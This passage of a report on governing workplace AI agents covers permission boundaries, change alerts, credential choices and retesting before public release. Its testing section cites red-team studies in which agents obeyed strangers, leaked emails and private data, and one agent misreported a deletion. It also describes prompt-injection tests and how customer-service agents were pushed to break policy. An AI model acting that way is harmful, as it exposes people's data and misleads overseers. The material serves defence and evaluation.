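Pasting the agent's answers into emails is harder to classify as a change in intended use, because the draft defines intended use as the use for which an AI system is designed, and support staff can change their habits without changing the design. But the draft also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning unintended uses that follow from people's predictable behaviour. A reviewer who considered the plan to share the agent with all staff could have predicted that support workers would use its answers in emails.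 The retailer could then have either approved that use with conditions or sampled the support team's requests to see whether it had begun.

### Too many alerts

If every changed setting triggered an alert, a company with 200 agents, each with five changes a month, would get 1,000 alerts a month. If most were for harmless changes, the people handling them would soon start dismissing them unread.

The company can reduce the number of alerts by writing down which changes don't need attention, as FedRAMP does with routine changes. Software can compare each new setting with the approved envelope and raise an alert only if it falls outside. If this removed 90% of the alerts, 100 would remain. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 17 hours a month, which is reasonable for a company of that size. Someone should still check a few of the dismissed changes occasionally, in case the envelope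 was too loosely worded.

An alert doesn't have to lead to a full review. The ISO/IEC 42005 draft suggests a shorter version of the assessment to find out whether the full one is necessary. For most of the 100 alerts, a few questions about audience, data and authority would probably be enough.

*Spec* separates alerts by how certain they are. A *hard signal* means the agent has crossed a written limit, for example by using an unapproved connector or reading a site outside its approved list. Someone should look at most of these within 15 to 30 minutes, and the system should block the action where possible. A *soft signal* is behavior that is only unusual, such as a jump in activity. The playbook calls for a person to look at soft signals before the company takes stronger action, because the cause may be innocent, such as a busy week before a holiday.

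The playbook's baseline covers tools, data, permissions, actions and activity levels, but not audience. Sharing the retailer's agent with all staff might therefore show up only as a jump in activity, and putting it on the website might show up only as more activity or a new version number. A company that adopts the playbook should add the agent's approved users and channels to the baseline.

### Makers who don't report changes

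A maker who expects a review to take weeks has a reason to describe a change as minor or not mention it. FedRAMP's system also depends on providers classifying changes honestly. *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, draft advice from May 2025, says the provider is "solely responsible" for deciding a change's category. It says the vast majority of changes are expected to be adaptive, and providers can decide on those without consulting an outside assessor.

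FedRAMP has controls over providers that many companies lack for their makers. Providers must keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request. Each notice names the person who approved the change. Under a formal plan to correct problems, FedRAMP can also make a provider delay changes or get approval in advance. A maker in a sales team probably keeps no such records and may not know that a change needs to be reported.

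For changes to settings, the best solution is for the platform to raise the alert automatically, whether or not the maker thinks the change is important. A company can also make it easier for makers to be honest by answering simple requests within a day or two. Someone other than the person who wants the change should judge whether it needs a review, because a maker with an impatient manager will find it easy to decide that adding a send button is minor.

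Habits are harder to detect, since often only the staff involved know about them. Penalties, such as those the Department of Veterans Affairs promised for misuse of its chat tools, could make people less willing to admit what they do. A company would probably learn more by asking teams how they use an agent and promising not to punish honest answers. It should compare their answers with a sample of requests, because people may not think pasting is a change worth mentioning.

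### Triggers that rely on incomplete records

An attribute trigger works only if the platform records the change. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's audit logs omitted some changes to agents' settings in 2025 and 2026. In August and September 2025, the logs didn't show when someone shared or published an agent, or changed its login or conversation-log settings. Microsoft rated the problem "Important" and fixed it by early October, but in later tests Datadog found that login and conversation-log changes were still logged inconsistently. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce this. Datadog sells software that monitors these logs, but it describes its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

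If the retailer had relied on those logs during the first gap, it could have missed both the sharing with all staff and the move to the website. A safer method is to read each agent's current settings every week and compare them with the approved envelope. The comparison would reveal an agent without a login even if no log showed who had removed the login. This method can miss a change that someone makes and reverses between checks, so it works best alongside the logs.

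A company can also test its triggers, much as Datadog tested the logs. It could create a dummy agent with no real data, remove its login requirement, share it widely and see whether an alert arrives. *Spec* includes similar tests for unapproved connectors and data. It also recommends making an approved change and checking that no alert appears once someone has updated the baseline. Repeating these tests every few months would show whether a platform update had broken a trigger.

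Even working triggers would miss a copy of the retailer's agent that a support worker had made under another name, because the copy wouldn't be on the company's list.

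## Permission boundaries that hold when the role changes

A change trigger works only if a person or software notices the change. A *permission boundary* is a technical limit on what an agent can reach or do, regardless of its instructions or its users' requests, so it can stop a role expansion that nobody has reported. If the furniture retailer had blocked public agents that require no login, the maker who tried to put the help-article agent on the website in October would have found the Publish button disabled. The maker would then have had to ask an administrator, and the retailer would have learned of the plan before any customer used the agent.

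### Whose access an agent uses

Two things limit what an agent can look up. One is the account whose credentials it uses. The other is its *allow-list*, the sources and actions that the organisation permits it to use. The agent can reach only what both allow:

- With user credentials, it reaches what both the user and the allow-list permit.
- With maker credentials, every user reaches what both the maker and the allow-list permit.

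When an app runs with a user's credentials, it can do only what both the app and the user have permission to do. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls this the "least privileged intersection" of the two sets of permissions. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an app with permission to update every employee's profile. An ordinary employee who runs the app doesn't gain the power to change a colleague's profile.

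Suppose the maker of an agent can read 40,000 documents, and the allow-list holds 5,000 of them. A staff member may read 1,200 of those 5,000, and the public may read 150.

| Credentials | Documents a staff member can reach | Documents the public can reach |
|---|---|---|
| User's | 1,200 | 150 |
| Maker's | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If someone opens this agent to the public by mistake, user credentials expose nothing that the public couldn't already read, while maker credentials expose 4,850 private documents. Even while the agent is internal, maker credentials let the staff member use it to read 3,800 documents that they couldn't open themselves.

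The difference grows as people add sources. Suppose a colleague adds 2,000 of the maker's personnel files to the allow-list, and neither the staff member nor the public may read them. With user credentials, the figures stay at 1,200 for the staff member and 150 for the public, but with maker credentials both rise to 7,000.

An agent can also have its own account. As with maker credentials, everyone who uses the agent can then reach whatever both the account and the allow-list permit, but the company can limit the account to a much smaller set of documents. If it gives the account access to 800 documents from the allow-list, a staff member and a stranger can both reach those 800. At least 650 of them are private, so the agent is still unsuitable for the public.

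User credentials limit what an agent reads, but not who sees the answer. If the staff member asks the agent a question in a chat channel that includes a supplier, the supplier can read an answer drawn from any of the 1,200 documents. A user's own access can also grow. Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents* reports that sharing an agent made with Agent Builder, another Microsoft tool, automatically gives the specific people it is shared with access to the SharePoint files tied to it. The agent still reads only what its user can open, but sharing it has added files to the 1,200 that user could already open.

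### Turning off maker credentials

Copilot Studio lets makers choose between user and maker credentials unless an administrator intervenes. Microsoft says user credentials are the default for tools, but that maker credentials are the default for "certain tools", so a reviewer should check each tool. A maker who switches from user to maker credentials gets a warning but can proceed.

Administrators can remove the choice for a whole environment. According to Microsoft, this immediately switches every tool of every agent there to user credentials, including those of agents already in use. It therefore corrects agents whose role has already expanded, without anyone having to find them first. On the retailer's website, a visitor whose question triggered the customer-records lookup would get a prompt to sign in to a system where they have no account, and the lookup would fail. According to a copy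 of Microsoft's notice on the website itelio, the control's general release date is 25 August 2026 and it is off by default.

The switch also breaks agents that run on a schedule or start in response to an event, because nobody is there to sign in. It would stop both an unattended agent that answers customers using its maker's access and a harmless one that compiles sales figures overnight. A company may well exempt the environment where such agents run. If it does, it should look more closely at what else makers build there.

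Microsoft has also been replacing one of its warnings with a block. A July roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026) describes a feature that prevents makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials. The preview was due that month and the general release in September.

### What the software blocks and what it only warns about

If the retailer had built its agent in Copilot Studio, administrators could have blocked at least four of the six steps that took it from internal drafts to the website. If they hadn't, makers would have seen warnings at most.

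| Step | Limit that could stop it | If no administrator has set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-records connector | Data policy that blocks the connector | The maker can add it |
| Sharing with all staff | Sharing limit | The maker gets a warning |
| Pasting answers to customers | None | No warning |
| Send button | Block on the email connector or its send action | The maker can add it |
| Sending low-value replies alone | Approval step that the maker can't edit | The maker can remove the approval |
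| Website without a login | Ban on chat without a login, or on website channels | The maker gets a warning |

The warnings come from an automatic scan before publication. Microsoft lists three changes that trigger it: removing the login, choosing maker credentials and sharing with everyone in the organisation.

A *data policy* is stricter. It sets which connectors and channels makers may use, either in one environment or across the whole organisation. When an agent breaks the policy, the maker cannot publish it but can download a list of violations. Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer supports exemptions for particular agents. But someone has to write the policy, because by default "every connector is available to every maker", according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*. A new policy also affects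 existing agents, which may fail the next time someone publishes or uses them.

Sharing limits have larger gaps. An administrator can stop makers from sharing an agent with groups and cap the number of individuals who may use it. Microsoft says new limits can take an hour to take effect and don't remove anyone who already has access. They also apply only to agents that require a login, so a maker who reaches a cap of 20 users could remove the login and let in everyone with the link. A company that caps sharing should also ban agents without a login, because the cap could otherwise lead makers to give more people access than they would have without it.

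The software may not behave as described, as Datadog found with Microsoft's audit logs. Administrators should therefore test bans with a dummy agent, just as they would test triggers.

### Keeping staff and customer agents apart

A company can put agents for staff and agents for customers in separate environments. In the staff environment, makers can connect internal data but can't publish to a website. In the customer environment, they can publish to a website but can connect only sources meant for the public. To put a staff agent on the website, a maker would have to rebuild it in the customer environment, where the customer-records connector isn't available. Keeping the environments separate also stops a website assistant from calling a staff agent through Connected Agents.

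The arrangement depends on which environments each policy covers. Microsoft lets administrators apply a policy to all environments, to a chosen list, or to all except a few. A policy for all environments automatically covers new ones. If the retailer's ban instead applies to a list of three environments, it won't cover a new one until an administrator adds it.

A ban on public channels needs similar care because no single setting covers them all. In Copilot Studio, one block covers the demonstration website, custom websites and mobile apps, while Facebook and WhatsApp each need their own. The ban also doesn't apply to the staff chat, where outside guests may be present.

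Data policies can also forbid combinations, such as access to customer data without a login, as in Microsoft's help desk agent. Administrators sort connectors into groups called "business" and "non-business", and an agent can't use connectors from both. Chat without a login counts as a connector and usually starts in the non-business group. If the retailer puts its customer-records connector in the business group, makers can't publish an agent that uses it without a login, whether they add the connector or remove the login first.

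However, the policy classifies connectors without checking the data that passes through them. A maker who exports the customer records to a spreadsheet and uploads it as a document has used a different connector, so the policy may allow the combination.

### Limits on recipients, actions and approvals

The retailer needs a narrower limit on its send button than a ban on email, which would also stop harmless reminders to colleagues. Administrators can block particular actions of a connector, so an agent could search a mailbox but not send from it. The address filters that Microsoft describes cover web requests, public websites and SharePoint, but not email recipients. To limit whom the agent can email, a company can have an engineer build a send tool that takes the address from the order record and leaves the agent to write the text. Another option is to check recipients just before sending,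 as in Voroshilov's experiment.

These limits control where a message goes, but not what it contains. A reply can go to the right customer and still include another customer's address. If the agent can also post to a shared channel, a limit on email doesn't cover those posts.

A company can require a person's approval for acts that are hard to undo, such as paying a refund, deleting a record or sending a letter that refuses a claim. The approval is most secure when the system that carries out the act enforces it. For example, a payment system can accept a refund only after someone in finance has released it. If the approval is just a step in the agent's design, a maker can delete it to save time, as the retailer's maker did in August.

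Approval fails when people stop reading what they approve, or when the system doesn't check who is approving, as in the ServiceNow demonstration. Software can add a faster check. Copilot Studio can send each planned action to an outside monitoring system, which has one second to block it, far too little time for a person to decide. Customers configure what happens if no answer arrives in time, according to Pangea, a security company whose product does this monitoring.

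### Grants that expire

Most permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent approved for a short project can keep its access for years. With an expiring grant, access ends unless someone renews it.

Microsoft's version is the *access package*, a bundle of permissions with rules about who approves it and when it ends. As the end date approaches, the agent's *sponsor*, the person accountable for its purpose and access, gets a notice and can request an extension, which may start a new approval process. Microsoft says that if the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses those permissions on the end date.

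Suppose the retailer had given its agent access to customer records in February for 90 days. The grant would have come up for renewal in May, a month after support staff began pasting answers to customers and a month before the send button. The approver could have discovered the pasting by asking what the agent was now used for, and no other boundary could have revealed it. Because an approver could also click "extend" without asking, the renewal form should require a description of current use and show the approved use beside it.

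Expiry also doesn't cover all of an agent's access. Access packages can include group memberships and permissions for many applications, but for agents they can't include roles in SharePoint sites or in SAP, the business software that many large companies use for finance and stock. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions assigned directly, outside a package, have no expiry date or approval step. An agent that uses its maker's credentials also keeps its access, because only the grant to the agent's own account expires and the maker's account still works.

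If a sponsor leaves the organisation, responsibility for the agent passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. This means someone is always accountable, but the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent and may extend its access for fear of breaking something.

### Identities and registries for agents

Expiring grants and access rules need an account to attach to. Older Copilot Studio agents appear in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, as ordinary applications, so a rule written for agents doesn't apply to them. In 2026, Microsoft began giving every new Copilot Studio agent its own identity. Its *Migrate Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID* dates the change to 18 March. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) found two other Microsoft pages on when administrators could no longer opt out, one giving May and the other July. A company looking for its older agents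 should therefore check every Copilot Studio agent created before August.

Automatic identities help reveal unreported copies of an agent, which change triggers miss. If a support worker copies the retailer's agent under another name, the copy gets its own identity and appears in the directory, even if the worker tells nobody.

Microsoft's Conditional Access rules control when an identity may sign in, and which rules cover an agent depends on the identity it uses. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* explains that rules for agents apply when an agent uses its own identity, but not when it acts on behalf of a user. Rules for "all users" leave out the user accounts that agents can now have. Since October 2026, Microsoft has offered a preview in which an agent gets its own account and mailbox. If a company moves an agent from its users' credentials to such an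 account, a rule for all users that used to cover the agent's work no longer does. According to KBY Technologies, these rules also need extra licences and don't cover access by API key, a password that one program uses to call another.

A *registry* lists an organisation's agents, with facts such as who owns each one and which tools it uses. Microsoft (2026) put its registry product, Agent 365, on general sale in May at $15 per user per month. If all 600 of the retailer's employees used agents for their own work, this would cost $9,000 a month. By November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents, according to Microsoft (2026). The company is extending Entra identities to agents built on other platforms, including those of Salesforce, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and expects to finish in December.

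The 50 million figure is a count of listed agents, whether or not their limits are suitable. Administrators should also check what the registry's controls do on each platform. Blocking a Copilot Studio agent removes it from Microsoft 365 apps such as Teams and Outlook. But Microsoft states that blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Foundry, its platform for developers, affects only Copilot Chat. An administrator who blocks a Foundry agent that also runs on the company's website might wrongly believe that customers can no longer reach it.

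### What permissions cannot catch

Permissions control what an agent can read and do, so they don't stop people from using the same output differently. If caseworkers at the housing office start deciding from the assistant's summaries alone, the assistant largely determines which families get a home. This crosses no permission boundary, because the assistant still reads the same files with the same credentials, sends nothing outside the office and changes no records.

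Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) notes that an agent may have legitimate access to information, but not every use of that information is appropriate. Tighter permissions wouldn't help the housing office, because an assistant has to be able to read the files to summarise them.

A limit in another system can help a little. The office's case software could block a decision until the caseworker has opened the applicant's file, and record how long the file stays open. Caseworkers could still rely on the summary without reading the file's eighty pages, so the office would still need to sample decisions and ask caseworkers what they relied on.

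### Whether tight limits push staff to unapproved tools

The argument for low barriers at the Department of Veterans Affairs also applies to technical limits, because staff who can't get an approved agent to do something may use an unapproved one.

Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, but the evidence doesn't show why. Some may have been avoiding a limit, while others may have had no approved agent or preferred a tool they already used at home. Researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with tight and loose limits, or follow one workplace before and after its limits change, to separate these explanations.

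There is better evidence that limits can be bypassed. Collab365 reports that even with the new sharing controls in Agent Builder, people can share an agent as a ZIP file for others to load into Teams. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that turning off agent identities may cause some products to fall back on ordinary application accounts without agent-specific tracking. An administrator who turned them off to reduce the number of agents could end up with just as many and less information about them.

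The objection is strongest against limits on everyday internal work. An employee who can't connect the approved agent to a spreadsheet can paste the spreadsheet into a private chatbot within seconds, putting the company's data where the company can't see it. A ban on public channels gives employees much less reason to switch, because a private chatbot can't replace an agent on the company's website. Blocking the send button is an intermediate case. If the retailer had blocked it, support staff would probably have kept pasting, which no setting records. But a person would still have handled each message, and the agent could not have begun replying alone in August.

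A company can therefore allow private experiments freely and apply stricter rules when an agent gains new users, sensitive data or the power to act. Copilot Studio can give each maker a personal environment for experiments, with stricter rules in environments whose agents reach other people. Microsoft also sells tools that look for unapproved agents on company computers, though they won't find a chatbot on an employee's own phone. Microsoft started in May with OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, and planned to add others such as Claude Code.

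They could still help a company test the objection on itself. The company could introduce a new limit in half its departments, wait two months, and compare how many unapproved agents turn up in each half. If the number rises only where the limit applies, the company should find out what employees there were trying to do and whether an approved agent could do it safely.

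## What to test again before an agent takes a new role

An agent can serve staff well for a year and still be unsafe for customers. Staff know the business, so they catch many wrong answers before anyone acts on them. They also ask different questions and are allowed to see more. An agent can properly tell one of the company's own buyers what a supplier charges for a table, but telling a customer would be a leak.

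Suppose an agent gets 1% of its answers wrong and staff ask it 200 questions a day. It makes two errors a day, and if staff catch 90% of them, one gets through every five days on average. The company then opens the agent to the public, who ask 20,000 questions a day, and nobody checks the answers. At the same error rate, 200 errors a day get through. That is 1,000 times as many, because there are 100 times as many questions and each error is ten times as likely to go uncaught.

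The company may not know that the error rate is 1%. If it counts only the errors that caused a problem, its records show 0.1%, because staff corrected the rest without telling anyone. The rate could also rise when customers start using the agent, since they may not know a product's name or may describe three problems in one message.

### How many clean tests are enough

Some failures, such as showing one customer another's address, are serious enough that a company wants them to be extremely rare. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

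After 300 trials without a failure, the company can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. Even then, an agent that answers 20,000 questions a day could fail twice a day.

Staff who ask 200 questions a day produce 30,000 trials in 150 days, but those trials can only support a limit on the failure rate for questions from staff. Someone also has to notice every failure. If an automatic grader catches only 80% of failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of about 1 in 8,000.

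The rule doesn't apply to attackers, who don't choose their questions at random. If one wording in 10,000 makes the agent reveal an order, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Testers who play attackers should look for any attack that works, not try to estimate a rate.

### Matching the tests to the change

When an agent needs a new review, the changes to its role determine which tests to add. The furniture retailer could run the following tests before it puts its help-article agent on the website or lets the agent pay refunds.

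| What changes | What to test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Accuracy at the new job | Have it answer 300 old customer emails, and compare its replies with what staff sent |
| Audience | Confidentiality, and behaviour with hostile users | Ask for supplier prices or another customer's address |
| Inputs | Resistance to planted instructions | Hide a command in a test email |
| Data and tools | Correct actions that someone can undo | Refund a dummy account, then reverse the payment |
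| Authority | Errors and fairness, by group of people affected | Compare refund decisions for customers who write in different languages |

The test for planted instructions should try several wordings in every field that an outsider can fill in. Testers should judge the agent by its actions, because it could follow a command in an email and then describe that email as suspicious in its summary.

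The retailer should also repeat its January tests, since a new connector or new instructions could make the agent worse at its old job.

### Confidentiality and requests from strangers

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether office agents can pass on what a recipient needs and leave out what the recipient shouldn't see. They used 125 invented tasks in which an agent searches sources such as emails, chats and meeting notes, then writes to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague, someone in another department or someone outside the company. Each task normally includes four pieces of information the recipient needs and four sensitive ones. A language model judged what each message disclosed and agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time.

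The nine models disclosed sensitive information in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also left out nearly half of the information that recipients needed. A confidentiality test should therefore measure usefulness too, because an agent can avoid leaks by withholding information that recipients need.

The models were generally more careful with outsiders. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 16.7% of external tasks, compared with 27.8% overall. Grok-3 did so in 45.8% of external tasks. There were only about 25 tasks for each type of recipient, so GPT-5's external figure represents about four messages. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

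The conditions that made GPT-5 leak are more useful for planning a test than the exact rates. It leaked more often when a task involved more pieces of information, and its leak rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources without first checking them for secrets. When Fu and colleagues then told it to withhold sensitive information, the rate fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed information it passed on also fell, from 93% to 81%. A company that tests with three short documents and a brief request would probably get a misleadingly good result.

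In those tasks, an employee gives the instructions and the outsider only receives a message, whereas a public agent takes requests directly from outsiders. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test of agents on sales and customer-service work, found near-zero awareness of confidentiality in every model it covered, though these models are now old.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents owners, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners, who had no authority over them, unless the request looked plainly harmful. One researcher told an agent that time was running out and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine.

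Another agent refused to give out a social security number that was in its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over with the number, bank details and medical information still in it. Testers should therefore ask for a secret in several ways, including by requesting the document that contains it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. They gave the agents more freedom than most companies would, including the ability to run commands without restriction on their own machines. Some attacks failed, such as a request for help faking an email's sender.

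### Customers who want an exception

Most difficult customers want something like a refund that the rules don't allow, rather than company secrets. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, a system built to play this kind of customer. CRAFT uses knowledge of the company's policy to plan what to say, and it got customer-service agents to break the rules more often than general tricks such as emotional manipulation did. Simple protections helped but didn't solve the problem.

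Companies often use a language model to play the customer because it can hold thousands of conversations overnight. According to *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), these simulated customers tend to be too cooperative. The retailer should instruct some of them to insist, lie about when they bought a table, or threaten a bad review.

A company also needs to know which of its rules the tests cover. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes measuring the share of policy rules that have at least a set number of tests designed to break them. For example, if an airline lets customers correct a passenger's details but not change the number of passengers, at least one test should have a customer ask the agent to remove a passenger. If the retailer has 40 rules on returns and tests designed to break ten of them, its coverage is 25%, and it can write tests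 for the other 30 without changing the existing ones. It also needs tests in which the customer is entitled to the refund, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would pass.

Agents still struggle when the rules are long and complicated. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, describes a test of this in *𝜏-knowledge* (2026). An agent for an invented bank has to search 698 documents, including internal procedures, and take an average of 9.5 actions per task. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt. By December, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* page was 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max.

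Leading models routinely score above 80% on Sierra's older tests, which cover airlines, shops and phone companies. A retailer whose agent explains delivery times can therefore expect much better results than a bank whose agent handles disputed payments. Neither should rely on public scores alone, because the tests don't cover its own documents and rules.

Sierra also measures how often a model completes the same task four times in a row. GPT-5.5, the leader when Sierra last updated its account, did so 20.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% for a single attempt. A company that runs each test once could approve an agent that fails the same task for the next customer, so it should repeat the important tests several times.

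### Actions and decisions

An agent that takes actions can do most of a task correctly and still cause harm. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a test of 657 business workflows in which agents use simulated office software. The test gives partial credit for unfinished work, but a workflow scores zero if the agent breaks any of its guardrails. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure but completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. Both models now have newer versions. A company testing a refund tool should use the share of workflows completed in full without a violation, because a refund of the right amount sent to the wrong account should count as a failure.

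Testers should check the result in the system that the agent changed. An agent in Shapira and colleagues' study reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox. The agent had instead wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. A test based only on the agent's report would have recorded a success. Reversing each action during the test would also show whether the company can undo it.

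When an agent gains new authority, testers should check which groups its errors affect. Suppose the retailer's agent decides refund claims and gets 2% of them wrong. If 95% of its customers write in English and 5% in Polish, that average could combine an error rate of 1.5% for English with one of 11.5% for Polish. The overall figure could therefore hide a serious problem for a small group.

A random sample of 1,000 claims would include about 50 in Polish. Even if the agent decided all 50 correctly, the rule of three would support only an error rate below about 6% for Polish claims. The retailer should test several hundred claims in each language. It should also count wrongly refused refunds separately from wrongly paid ones, because customers lose money in the first case and the company does in the second. The retailer may not know its customers' age or ethnicity, but it can check for unequal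 treatment by submitting pairs of invented claims that differ only in the customer's name.

If an agent has gained authority because staff stopped editing its drafts, the test should use the drafts as the agent wrote them. The company may already have these drafts, since many email systems keep both the draft and the version an employee sent.

### How long a result stays valid

Continued monitoring, which the Department of Veterans Affairs requires for Ambient AI Scribe, is harder than it sounds. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches with a checklist covering nine areas, including delays, interruptions and sound quality.

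The average score hardly changed, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between interviews.) A second reviewer, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. As this reviewer took on about half of the work, the stricter scoring offset the agent's improvement. After correcting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.102 standard deviations a month.

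A lenient new reviewer could hide a decline in the same way. Subtracting a fixed amount from one person's scores wouldn't correct for this, because the second reviewer was much stricter about delays, almost equally strict about frozen video, and reported fewer critical failures. A company that compares an agent before and after a role change needs at least one person who scores both rounds, and a set of cases that two people both score. If a language model does the grading, the company should treat a new version of that model as a new reviewer.

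Zara's performance also changed when the firm's records showed no reason for it. micro1 released three relevant updates during the study, but the largest jump in the corrected score, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May or on 1 June, about seven weeks after the most recent update. The data aren't enough to determine the cause. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, the supplier may have altered a model without changing its name, or the mix of applicants may have changed.

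Zhang and Esposito used these unexplained changes to estimate how long a result stays informative. They put the typical weekly change at 0.086 standard deviations. If the changes are random, their combined size grows with the square root of time, reaching about 0.19 after five weeks. The small uncertainty in the last measurement brings the total to about 0.20, as large as the biggest change the researchers saw around any update. So after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

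Five weeks is a rough figure for one agent, with a plausible range of one to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement came in a single step, and when the researchers left that step out, they found no clear sign that the overall score was drifting. Results can therefore stay accurate for months and then become wrong within days, so a company can't tell from a result's age whether it is still accurate.

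Their model also gives a formula for how often to evaluate the agent. When each round of scoring is accurate, the best interval is about √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of a round, q is how fast the agent's performance varies, and κ is the cost to the company of not knowing how well the agent is working. κ rises in proportion to the number of conversations. If an agent goes from 200 questions a day to 20,000 and nothing else changes, the interval should shrink by a factor of ten, for example from every 20 weeks to every two. A company will rarely know these quantities well enough to use the formula exactly, but a schedule that worked when only staff used the agent will be much too slow once the public does.

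### What suppliers disclose

A company that wants to rely on its supplier's safety tests may not find any published results. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on 30 agents for their index, based at MIT. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four products had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model behind it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of these is a platform for building company agents.

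Such platforms disclosed the least, with no public information for 69 of 104 safety entries. The AI Agent Index's entry on ServiceNow's product, *AI Agents*, lists "None found" for the risks the company evaluated, its safety results, outside testing and performance benchmarks. Customers control who can use each agent and what data it can reach.

A supplier may have run tests even where the researchers recorded "None found", because they used only public information and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. A large customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement, and should ask for it before signing a contract. But even a supplier that shares all its results can't test an agent with the retailer's documents and customers, so those results can't show whether this agent is ready for the website.

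### Releasing the agent in stages

If the retailer's agent passes the new tests, the retailer could first show it to a small share of website visitors, about 200 chats a day, and have staff read every chat the same day. After two weeks, staff would have read about 2,800 chats. If 1% contained errors, that would be about 28 chats, enough to reveal common problems such as confusion between two similar sofas.

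Two weeks is too short to rule out rare failures. If none of the 2,800 chats leaked private data, the rule of three would put the leak rate below about 1 in 930, which could still mean 21 leaks a day at 20,000 chats a day. The retailer should build an order lookup that returns one order, and only after the customer has proved who they are, instead of trying to prove by testing that an agent with access to every order will never reveal the wrong one.

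The retailer should write its stop conditions before the release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad week. It should stop the agent at once if the agent leaks another customer's data. For ordinary errors, the retailer could check 300 chats a week and stop the agent if eight or more contain errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule would stop the agent by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the rate had risen to 3%, the rule would stop the agent in the first week about two-thirds of the time, and almost certainly within a month.

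Someone also has to be able to stop the agent. According to Staufer and colleagues, some business platforms only let companies stop all their agents or withdraw the whole deployment. The retailer may therefore need to close the website channel instead. It should practise this before launch, including transferring waiting customers to a person.

A named approver should decide whether to move to full release. The approver could be the head of customer service, but not the maker who built the website version. The approval should record the new envelope, the model version, the test results, any known faults the approver accepts, the stop conditions and an expiry date. The first full approval might last six weeks, and later ones could last longer if results stay steady.

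The website channel should close if nobody renews its approval, just as access ends when a temporary grant expires. Before renewing the approval, the approver should look at recent chats as well as the original test scores.

Reviewers should give an overall rating alongside any checklist. When micro1 tested changes to Zara before release, reviewers' average overall rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the checklist scores barely moved. micro1 did not release the changes to applicants in that form, although the records don't show whether the reviewers' scores were the reason.

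### The cost of testing again

Managers may object that retesting is too slow and expensive, and that customers are waiting for a service that already works. They are right that the hardest tests are expensive. micro1 paid its reviewers an average of $7,806 a month over six months to score about 3,500 recordings, including some from before release, or about $13 per recording. At that price, having people score 30,000 trials would cost about $400,000.

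Few role changes need anything like that. Scoring 300 old customer emails at the same price would cost about $4,000, and the actual cost would probably be lower because reading an email takes less time than watching an interview. If each chat takes two minutes to read, staff would spend about 93 hours reading those from the two-week trial. Software can check many results, such as whether a refund reached the right account, leaving people to judge tone and unusual cases.

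Whether evaluation pays for itself is harder to establish. At micro1, complaints about interviews fell relative to reports of technical problems, and by September the firm was getting about 430 fewer a month than if the earlier pattern had continued. Zhang and Esposito calculate that, assuming each complaint costs $100 to handle, the programme would cover its reviewers' pay if it caused 18% of that reduction. They can't tell whether it did, because the firm evaluated the agent throughout and had no comparison without evaluation. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time.

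Delaying the release may leave customers waiting two days for an email while a reasonably accurate agent sits unused. The employees who write those emails also make mistakes, so the retailer should measure their error rate on the same 300 emails. If the agent makes fewer errors than they do, there is a strong case for a limited release even if it isn't perfect.

If the retailer can't afford to test an agent that looks up orders, it can instead launch one that answers only from published product manuals. That agent could still give bad advice about assembling a wardrobe, but it would have no access to customer data or refunds, so the retailer could skip the tests for data leaks and misdirected refunds.
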